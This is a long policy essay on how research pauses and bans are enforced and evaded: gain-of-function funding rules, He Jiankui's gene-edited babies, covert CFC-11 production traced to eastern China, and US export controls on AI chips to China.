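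Biologists had already paused research twice by agreement among themselves. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Western laboratories appear to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. Soviet weapons scientists were secretly taking up the same techniques and had no reason to wait. In January 2012 about forty influenza researchers announced a sixty-day halt to work on how bird flu might spread between mammals, after two such studies caused alarm. The halt lasted a year. Both pauses depended on a fairly small group of researchers who knew one another and decided for themselves when to resume.

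### The funding pause of 2014

*Gain of function* means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of this research is uncontroversial. The dispute is about work that could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic if it escaped. Supporters hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics reply that researchers could learn as much from computer models and other safer methods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

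On 17 October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.

The pause was limited. In an FAQ that November, the U.S. government (2014) explained that it had stopped affected work done under contract but had only asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Monitoring of natural flu strains, computer modelling and work that produced no infectious virus could continue. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project in writing if it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Officials planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months.

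Counts of the affected projects differ. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, first identified 18 that might fall under the pause and wrote to their lead scientists at 14 institutions. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Francis Collins, then the NIH director, later put the number paused at 21, of which 10 eventually received money through case-by-case exemptions. The Congressional Research Service could not determine with certainty which projects had actually stopped.

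Scientists with exemptions were exempt producers who broke no rule. Still, ten exemptions out of 21 is a lot for an exception written for urgent need, and the number was high partly because the pause covered work that few people feared. Some scientists were adapting the MERS virus to sicken mice so they could test treatments, and the NIH let some experiments resume within about two months. Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist who had criticised other virus experiments, called it "reasonable and prudent" to end the moratorium for coronavirus work, as Clinical Leader (2014) reported.

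The bird flu researchers waited much longer. When the pause ended in December 2017, Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin said his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, hoped to resubmit proposals that the NIH had approved and then put on hold. Kawaoka and Fouchier had led the two studies that started the controversy, so the pause did delay some of the work that worried people most. It also affected Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam, because he wanted American funding.

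### Work that the pause did not reach

The government could only ask scientists who did not need federal money to stop. It encouraged them to do so "regardless of the source of their funding", BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported. Even in 2025, the United States had no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A partial exception is a programme that controls who may hold certain listed germs and toxins.

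The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector conducts about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Most of that private research probably does not involve enhancing viruses, so the estimate measures how much research the government could not see into, but gives little indication of how much was dangerous. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had warned of an accidental pandemic, argued in 2017 that the moratorium should extend to privately funded research.

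An unnamed NIH official also alleged something closer to tolerated noncompliance. Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) quotes a Vanity Fair article in which the official said that "everyone's gone wink-wink" and carried on with gain-of-function research despite the pause. If this is true, the funder knew and did nothing. But the allegation comes from one anonymous source, who also said that banning gain-of-function research would ban "all of virology". If the official was using the term that broadly, the pause would not have covered most of what "everyone" was doing.

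The best-known dispute concerns coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology under an NIH grant from 2014. Critics argue that the pause should have covered it. Defenders reply that both the original and the altered viruses could infect human cells, so the work had enhanced nothing. The NIH reportedly agreed with the defenders. As with home wine-making under Prohibition, the argument was over what the rule meant, but here the agency that funded the work also decided whether it was allowed. That gave the NIH an obvious interest in reading the rule narrowly, though its reading could still be correct.

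### From case-by-case review to a funding ban

In December 2017 the NIH's parent agency, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals. Reviewers had to ask whether a project was scientifically sound, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the possible benefits justified the risks. Collins described the change as "just a way of regularizing the process".

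As of July 2025, the NIH had sent only four projects for department-level review since the system began, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Three went ahead after changes, and HHS did not fund the fourth. The low number could mean that researchers were avoiding risky proposals, or that the people deciding what to refer were reading the definition narrowly. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because HHS publishes only part of what it knows about these reviews. No other department set up a review process.

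A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that blocked it and called for a stricter one within 120 days. In the meantime, agencies had to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research". In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accused researchers of using "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight.

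NIH staff and leadership then disagreed over which projects to suspend. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed many that they judged did not. The NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement reposted by OncoDaily as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said the staff had made their assessment "inappropriately". Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, complained that Memoli had overruled the agency's experts. By its count, the NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, and Memoli flagged 172 more in a letter. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. Forty organisations protested in a letter led by ASM (2025),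 the American microbiologists' society.

The 2014 pause probably covered too little research, and the 2025 suspension almost certainly covered too much. Both rules depended on predicting what an experiment might produce, and the people best able to predict this were virologists and the officials who fund them.

The new policy arrived more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. Unlike the 2014 pause, it applies to all pathogens. A single independent body will review borderline proposals, and agencies can ask it for a faster decision in an emergency or for national security.

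The policy also adds some verification, which the earlier pause lacked. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A violator can lose current funding and access to federal life science money for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must report dangerous work that others pay for. Laboratories that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote in the policy, covering everyone would require a new law.

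Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control for years, thought the policy might turn out either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease. About 40 projects from 2025 were still on hold that September. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), they must wait until the agencies have issued detailed rules and set up the review body. Those steps were due in October and November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The temporary halt for three kinds of virus has become a permanent ban on federal funding, which still doesn't cover private research.

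### The rules on edited embryos before 2018

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo so that the resulting child and that child's descendants carry the change. It became feasible after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. When He Jiankui created gene-edited babies, many countries had their own rules, which varied widely in strength. There was no global moratorium, though people often say he broke one.

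| Place | Rule before 2018 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nobody may implant a genetically altered embryo, though licensed laboratories may study them | Crime, up to ten years in prison |
| Germany | Nobody may alter the human germ line | Crime, up to five years in prison |
| Council of Europe states that ratified the 1997 Oviedo Convention | No intervention may aim to change descendants' genes | Treaty, which Britain and Germany have not joined |
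| United States | No federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, and since December 2015 the drug regulator may not consider applications for trials | Budget clauses that Congress has to renew |
| China | Health ministry rules of 2003 forbade gene manipulation of embryos for reproduction | Regulation without a specific criminal penalty |

A 2020 survey of 106 countries by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it, and many of the others had no relevant rule.

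Scientists' own statements left room for argument. An international summit in December 2015 concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved safety questions and society broadly agreed. It did not call this a moratorium or say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. In February 2017 the US National Academies went further, concluding that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. He Jiankui cited that report in his defence. His project met hardly any of the report's conditions, but an ambitious researcher could read the report as a sign that opinion was shifting in favour of such trials.

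### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had trained at Rice and Stanford in the United States. From March 2017 his team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and one couple later dropped out. He edited embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Doctors already had a safe way to prevent infection from the father at conception, so the embryos had no medical need for the change.

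Twin girls, known by the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. A third child, often called Amy, was born to another couple in 2019. Other scientists concluded from the data He Jiankui presented that the twins did not carry the exact natural mutation he had meant to copy, and that the editing might not have affected all their cells equally. Nobody has published an independent examination of the children.

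On 25 November 2018, the journalist Antonio Regalado revealed He Jiankui's gene-editing project in MIT Technology Review after finding it in a Chinese trial register. He Jiankui then released videos he had prepared for a planned announcement, and three days later he defended the work at a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He apparently expected some praise, but the organisers called his work irresponsible, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned it in an open letter, and within days the Chinese government ordered him to stop.

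### The people who knew

Several scientists had known about He's project for months. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford specialist in gene therapy, heard of the plan in February 2018 and told He that it was wrong. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, learned of the pregnancy that spring. Quake advised He to get ethical approval and understood that He had done so. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate on the advisory board of one of He's companies, replied to the news by email, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello stayed on the board until the story broke. Michael Deem, He's doctoral supervisor at Rice, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some participants gave consent, though his lawyers later denied that he had done any human research on the project. Stanford investigated its own scientists and found that they had not taken part and had raised serious concerns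 with He.

None of them alerted the public or, as far as anyone has shown, the Chinese authorities. Some of their reasons were ordinary. He had told them in confidence, scientists do not normally reveal a colleague's unpublished work, and some believed that a hospital had approved the project. It was also unclear whom a professor in California should contact about an experiment in Shenzhen.

A warning in February might have prevented the twins' birth, since the pregnancy had only just begun by April. A warning in the summer could still have mattered to the third child, because the second pregnancy was still early in late November. The approval certificate was forged, so a single call to the hospital might have exposed the project.

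### Punishment and new rules

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because no Chinese criminal law dealt with edited embryos. The court found that the defendants had forged the ethics papers, sent other men for blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers and used doctors who did not know what they were implanting.

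China closed the gap in March 2021, when its criminal code made it an offence to implant an edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Ethical guidelines in 2024 again ruled out clinical research of this kind. In 2021 a committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended an international register of genome editing research and a confidential way to report work that looks illegal or unsafe. Confidential reporting would address the problem that Porteus and the others faced, but only if people were willing to use it.

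He Jiankui's experiment was not tolerated noncompliance under the strict definition. The foreign scientists had information about it but no authority over him, and no public evidence shows that a Chinese regulator knew before November 2018. The authorities acted quickly once they found out. The gap in the law affected what prosecutors could charge, but it probably did not cause the experiment, because He went to great trouble to get round the 2003 rules and so must have known that they applied.

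Weak official detection explains most of it. Many people knew, but they didn't tell anyone who could act. In the terms of the earlier algebra, the chance of official detection was low, but the chance of a response after it was close to one. One colleague speaking out would have helped more than additional laboratory inspectors.

### Rebrikov and the calls for a moratorium

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, among them Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. They suggested that governments voluntarily pledge to allow no clinical use for perhaps five years, and did not ask for a treaty. After that, each country could decide for itself whether to allow it, once it had announced its plans and debated them in public. Other prominent researchers, including CRISPR's co-inventor Jennifer Doudna, preferred strict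 regulation, partly because they doubted that a moratorium would stop someone like He.

A test came within three months, when Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* in June 2019 that he wanted to implant embryos with an edit similar to He's. He later proposed instead to edit embryos for couples who would otherwise have deaf children. Russian law on the question was unclear, and Rebrikov said he would seek official approval. In July the WHO's director-general urged regulators everywhere not to allow further work of this kind for the time being, and in October the Russian health ministry said that clinical use would be premature. Rebrikov has not reported any pregnancy.

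The restraint seems to have worked here, and the main difference from He's case was that Rebrikov asked first. Publicity gave the ministry time to refuse. He might have stopped anyway for technical reasons, as he was still running safety experiments when the ministry spoke.

Governments did not adopt the five-year moratorium. In March 2023 a third international summit, in London, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members treat patients by editing cells that do not pass to children, so another scandal over gene-edited babies could do them serious harm. Unlike many scientific bodies, they therefore have a commercial reason to defend the norm against heritable editing.

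### Companies that want to edit embryos

By then private firms had begun to announce embryo-editing research. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, started in 2025 to prevent inherited disease. Preventive, in San Francisco, said that October it had raised about $30 million. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the firm had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A third firm, Bootstrap Bio, has reportedly considered Honduras. Manhattan Genomics and Preventive both say they will study safety first, and Preventive has said it will not go on to make babies if the research shows the method is unsafe.

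Laboratory research of this sort is legal in much of the United States if it is privately funded. The companies are therefore not breaking the law, and the federal funding ban that has kept most American universities out of the field does not apply to them. They would face a legal barrier only if they tried to start a pregnancy. American regulators cannot consider an application for that, so a company would have to get the law changed, break it or go abroad.

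Going abroad has a precedent in the case of John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who announced in 2016 the birth of a boy conceived with genetic material from three people. The technique was different, but the United States did not permit it either. Zhang had carried out the transfer in Mexico, where he said there were "no rules". The American regulator responded mainly with a letter in 2017 telling him to stop marketing the procedure.

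None of the three firms had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. Implanting an edited embryo is still a crime in Britain, Germany and China, and no country is known to have licensed it.

### Did the norm fail or hold?

The argument that the moratorium on gene-edited babies failed rests on more than the three children who were born. He Jiankui carried out the experiment in a country whose rules forbade it, after years of international statements against it, and eminent colleagues who disapproved kept his secret. Seven years later, investors were openly putting tens of millions of dollars into companies with the same goal. A rule that depends on scientists' disapproval has little force against people who don't need scientists' approval, and these companies may not need it.

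However, no birth from an edited embryo has come to light since Amy's, although many fertility clinics could buy the tools. He Jiankui lost his post and went to prison. Other scientists did not treat his experiment as permission to try their own, so there was no reactive violation of the sort American officials feared over nuclear weapons. China made its law stricter, and Rebrikov deferred to a ministry. Even the companies describe their work as safety research, which suggests they still feel a need to justify it.

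The absence of other known births is weaker evidence than it looks that the norm against editing embryos has held. He Jiankui wanted fame and had hired a publicist, but a clinic that served rich clients discreetly would leave only a healthy-looking child and a few private records, and no inspector anywhere tests newborns for signs of editing. Few people have had much reason to break the norm anyway, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos and choose an unaffected one.

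The moratorium on heritable editing has probably slowed the practice a good deal by keeping mainstream clinics and universities away, even though it has almost no means of detecting a secret attempt. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding had much the same weakness, but a violation involving embryos results in a child, and the parents, the doctors or eventually the child may decide to talk.

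## Ozone-destroying chemicals: exemptions and a hidden source that was found

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit these gases, and it now has 198 parties. After the protocol's ban on CFCs was complete, factories, at least some of them in eastern China, almost certainly kept making one of the gases in secret. Scientists detected the extra emissions in air samples, and most of them stopped within about a year of the finding's announcement.

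The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Each government reports every year how much of the ozone-destroying chemicals it makes, imports and exports, and another government that doubts the figures cannot demand entry to a factory. The rules cover making and trading new gas but allow people to keep using old gas. The owner of a 1985 refrigerator can therefore legally keep running it, and airliners still carry halon 1301, a fire-fighting gas that rich countries stopped making in 1994.

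### Who could go on producing

At first the protocol required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The parties tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992, when they set 1 January 1996 as the end of CFC production in developed countries. Developing countries had a grace period in which they could increase their use, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Their deadline was 1 January 2010, so factories in China could legally make CFCs for fourteen years after factories in Germany had to stop.

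The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990, also pays the extra costs developing countries incur in complying. In 1999 the fund's board agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants. China reported that it had ended production in July 2007, apart from a small amount for medical inhalers.

Developed countries could ask for exemptions after their own deadlines. An *essential use* had to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, with no feasible alternative. Most of the gas exempted this way went into asthma inhalers, some of which stayed on sale in the United States until the end of 2013. *Critical uses* applied to methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers pumped into soil. In 2005, when developed countries were supposed to stop using it, the parties allowed American growers more than a third of what the country had used in 1991. But an exemption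 that lapses unless renewed is much easier to end than a permanent one. Growers had to justify each request again, and by 2017 the United States had no critical uses left.

The exemption for *feedstock*, a chemical that a factory uses up in making another chemical, has no end date and no limit on production. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the exemption rested on the assumptions that only 0.5 per cent of the feedstock would escape into the air and that feedstock production would decline. The exemption also keeps carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFCs, in legal production. As with industrial alcohol under Prohibition, anyone who can divert the legal supply has most of what they need to break the law.

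### Russia's late phase-out

The protocol classed Russia and most other former Soviet states as developed countries, so they had to meet the 1996 deadline and were not entitled to money from the Multilateral Fund. Their economies had since collapsed. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland jointly told the other parties that they would have trouble complying.

The parties had adopted a procedure for this in 1992. An Implementation Committee of ten parties looks into a shortfall, negotiates a plan with the government concerned and recommends to the yearly meeting of all parties how to respond. The response can be help, a formal caution or the suspension of rights under the treaty. A government can report itself, and the committee treated the joint statement as such a report.

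In December 1995 the parties asked Russia for a detailed phase-out plan and yearly data. They also limited its exports of the banned gases largely to other former Soviet states, despite Russia's objections. In return they supported Russia's requests for money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that could pay where the Multilateral Fund could not. In 1998 ten donor governments agreed to help close Russia's seven CFC plants, which stopped production in December 2000, almost five years late.

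The other parties tolerated Russia's noncompliance, but on written terms. They knew what Russia was making and had agreed how it would stop. They also had leverage, because Russia wanted the money, which the donors could withhold. The delay still did some damage outside Russia. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of cheap CFCs, much of it apparently Russian, into the United States and western Europe. They often labelled the CFCs as recycled gas, which was legal to trade.

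The parties have rarely done more than offer help and issue cautions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they first suspended a party's trading rights in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs, the gases that replaced many CFCs.

### The slowdown in the decline of CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly to make foam, and it accounts for about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production. The gas was still leaking from old foam and cooling equipment, which held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008, but that leakage should have shrunk each year.

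Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the gas had risen. They worked mostly at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Its concentration in the atmosphere fell by 0.85 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4 per cent a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

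Emissions can be worked out from the rate of decline, because the rate at which nature destroys the gas is roughly known:

emissions = natural loss − observed fall.

A molecule of CFC-11 survives for about 57.5 years on average, so about 1.7 per cent of the total disappears each year. The air held roughly 5.4 million tonnes in 2016, so the natural loss was about 94,000 tonnes. The observed fall of 0.4 per cent was about 22,000 tonnes, so people must have released around 72,000 tonnes. A fuller calculation by Montzka and colleagues gave emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, compared with 54,000 for 2002 to 2012. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

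The natural loss is the weak point in this calculation. CFC-11 breaks down only high in the stratosphere, so a few years of unusual air circulation can slow the loss and look like new emissions. When the team simulated the actual weather of those years, they found that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate, but the weather could not explain all of it. The gap in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most industry is, and the Southern had widened by half, and the simulations reproduced this only if emissions had risen. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air rich in industrial gases from eastern Asia also began to carry extra CFC-11 after 2012.

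Old foam was an unlikely source because the share of its stored gas leaking each year would have had to double in fifteen years, and emissions were falling in the United States, where many of the oldest foams are. The remaining explanation was unreported new production. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist outside the team, called it "rogue production" (Associated Press, 2018).

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

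Measurements at remote sites can show that somebody is emitting a gas, but they are poor at showing where. To locate the source, scientists used closer stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, both of which are sometimes downwind of Chinese industry.

Instruments record how far the concentration rises above the clean background when a polluted plume arrives. A computer model then uses weather data to trace where that air had been over the previous days. Researchers look for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the peaks and troughs measured over several years. Because the air in a single plume has crossed many provinces, they use hundreds of plumes carried by different winds to narrow down where the emissions came from.

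In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol reported that it had traced roughly half the global increase in emissions to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than before, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as the researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world, including much of China, so the study did not rule out other sources.

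It also could not identify a factory or an industry, but journalists and campaigners had already supplied some of that evidence. In the summer of 2018, the *New York Times* reported illegal use of CFC-11 in Shandong, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based campaign group, said that 18 foam companies in ten provinces had admitted using it. The companies said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. China had also begun to restrict the main legal substitute in 2013, which may help explain when the cheating started.

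### China's response and the fall in emissions

Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018 and placed supervisors at plants that produce carbon tetrachloride. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent the head of a foam company to prison for ten months after the firm bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11. The cases China made public involved far less gas than the air measurements implied, so either the inspectors missed the larger producers or they had already shut down.

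The other parties asked for information and more monitoring but never formally found China in breach. This leniency did little harm, since China was acting against the producers. It is harder to say whether anyone had tolerated them earlier. The Conversation (2019) reported that the authorities had closed some illegal plants over the past several years, so officials knew that such production existed. There is no public evidence that the national government knew its scale. Local officials may have known, since foam makers talked about it fairly openly to strangers.

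Two studies in February 2021 reported that emissions had dropped. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years (world 2014–2018, eastern China 2014–2017) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The global ranges overlap, but the fall is more certain than the overlap implies. Much of the uncertainty comes from the lifetime of the gas, and an error in the lifetime shifts every year's estimate in the same direction, so it largely cancels when comparing years. NOAA estimates the global drop at 17,000 tonnes, give or take 7,000. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of it, though the share could be between 30 and 90 per cent.

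The exposure of 2018 probably explains only part of the drop. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, fell in eastern China one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did. This suggests that production was already declining in 2017, before the discovery became public. China was then closing many polluting factories as part of a wider clean-up, and some illegal CFC plants may have closed too. Publicity probably ended the remaining production and discouraged producers from starting again.

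The UN's scientific assessment confirmed that the rogue emissions had declined significantly since 2018 (Axios, *UN report*, 2023). Measurements to 2024 show that China's CFC-12 emissions had fallen by 72 per cent since 2016. NOAA (2026) judged in November that the ozone layer's long-term recovery was on track, although weather had caused greater ozone losses that year.

### What the monitoring missed

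Hidden production had probably begun by 2013. NOAA scientists presented the slowdown at conferences in 2016 but could not yet tell whether emissions or air circulation explained it. They published in May 2018, and tracing about half the increase in emissions to a region took another year. The violation therefore ran for about five years before anyone announced it, even though the gas has no natural source and instruments can measure it in parts per trillion.

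The violation may have started earlier. Scientists had expected the decline to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as reported production fell to zero, but its rate stayed constant for a decade. Somebody may already have been cheating, or old foams may have leaked more than the models assumed. The monitors could measure total emissions well, but to identify the illegal part they had to subtract the legal part, which they knew only roughly. For the same reason, NOAA could only estimate that 2019 emissions were between 2,000 and 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without the violation.

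Foam added to the delay because it holds most of its gas for decades. The factsheet estimates that the secret production left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of gas in new products worldwide, more than had escaped into the air by then. Air sampling can detect such a gas only as it leaks, so it understates how much a violator is making. Anyone looking for physical signs of a hidden AI project would similarly need to ask how long the signs take to appear and whether they stand out from the background.

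Nobody has identified the sources of the remaining increase. About three-quarters of the world's CFC-12 emissions in 2024 have also not been traced to any country. The stations that detected the emissions from eastern China were in the right place partly by luck, and the parties have been slow to add more. The Ozone Secretariat reported that at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties could not agree on operating arrangements for countries that would host new stations or on measures against illegal trade. They agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years.

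At the same meeting, the parties discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Its measured levels in the air also imply more emissions than governments report. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged each other to share measurements voluntarily. The response has lagged behind detection, as it did for years with Soviet germ weapons.

### Why the cheating did limited damage

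The harm from CFCs depends on the total amount that everyone releases over the years. At the peak in the late 1980s, the world emitted about 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. The secret producers added around 13,000 tonnes a year, less than 4 per cent of that, so the ban kept most of its benefit even while they were operating. Finding them two years sooner would have prevented roughly two years' worth of damage. With a weapon, or any technology where one violator can do most of the harm alone, a two-year delay in finding the violator might wipe out the ban's entire benefit.

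The new emissions slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22 per cent over three years, according to Montzka and colleagues. If production had continued for decades, it could have substantially delayed the ozone layer's recovery. NOAA expects this episode to add less than 2.5 per cent to atmospheric chlorine, as long as the producers do not start again.

Other governments also had little reason to copy the violation. Cheap insulating foam gives a country no military advantage, and by 2013 manufacturers everywhere could buy substitutes. Any reactive violations were probably by companies responding to other companies. A Shandong foam maker who obeyed the law had to compete with others who saved money by breaking it, which may be how the practice spread. Such companies are also easier to stop than a military, because they want only profit, and inspections and fines can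 take that away. The Chinese government had no evident interest in protecting a few small chemical plants at the cost of its reputation.

Legal production now looks like a bigger threat to the ozone layer than covert production. If nothing changes, feedstock-related emissions will amount to about 3.6 per cent of production between 2024 and 2100, seven times the share that the exemption assumed. That could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The factories responsible are exempt, so closing covert ones would not reduce these emissions. The parties would have to change the exemption, but in November 2025 they postponed a decision on feedstocks.

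## AI chip export controls: a restriction already being broken

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before selling the most powerful AI chips to China. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. The controls are the closest existing example of a restriction on something frontier AI needs.

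The export controls aim to slow one country and leave American developers free to buy as many chips as they can afford, so they are not a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants the United States to keep "holding the line on export controls". China never agreed to the controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal there. The Chinese government helped to close illegal CFC plants, but it has no reason to help enforce the chip controls.

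### How the rules changed

The rules rate a chip by its *total processing performance*, which is how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

| Date | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips that score at least 4,800 and have very fast links to other chips | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
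| October 2023 | Link speed no longer matters, and the licence also covers Chinese firms' units abroad | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 for China |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | China discourages its firms from buying it |
| January 2026 | Government considers licences for chips up to about the level of the H200 | Some sales follow later in the year |
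| November 2026 | Licence needed to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms | Existing providers must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue |

Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just under the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule that ended those sales also added measures against circumvention, including the worldwide licence requirement for firms headquartered in China.

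As of early December 2026, a Chinese company can seek a licence for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The government still refuses most applications for anything faster, according to the Compute Law Blog. The H200, an H100 with more memory, falls within the limits, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not.

Chinese developers can get restricted computing power by buying it with American permission, by using it abroad or by smuggling it in. Only smuggling is clearly a violation, though people often describe all three as leakage.

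### Chips sold with permission

Washington has relaxed the rules for commercial and diplomatic reasons. It stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The same day, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty to smuggling chips, some of them H200s.

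Under the January 2026 rule, the government reviews applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, check who will use them and certify that American customers have enough supply, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow up to one million chips into China, about four times what China could make itself that year. That would exceed the best estimate of the total smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

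Actual sales were much smaller. InvestingLive (2026) reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers by the end of May, but none had received chips because Beijing had not approved the imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, which would be about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. In November the company said it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

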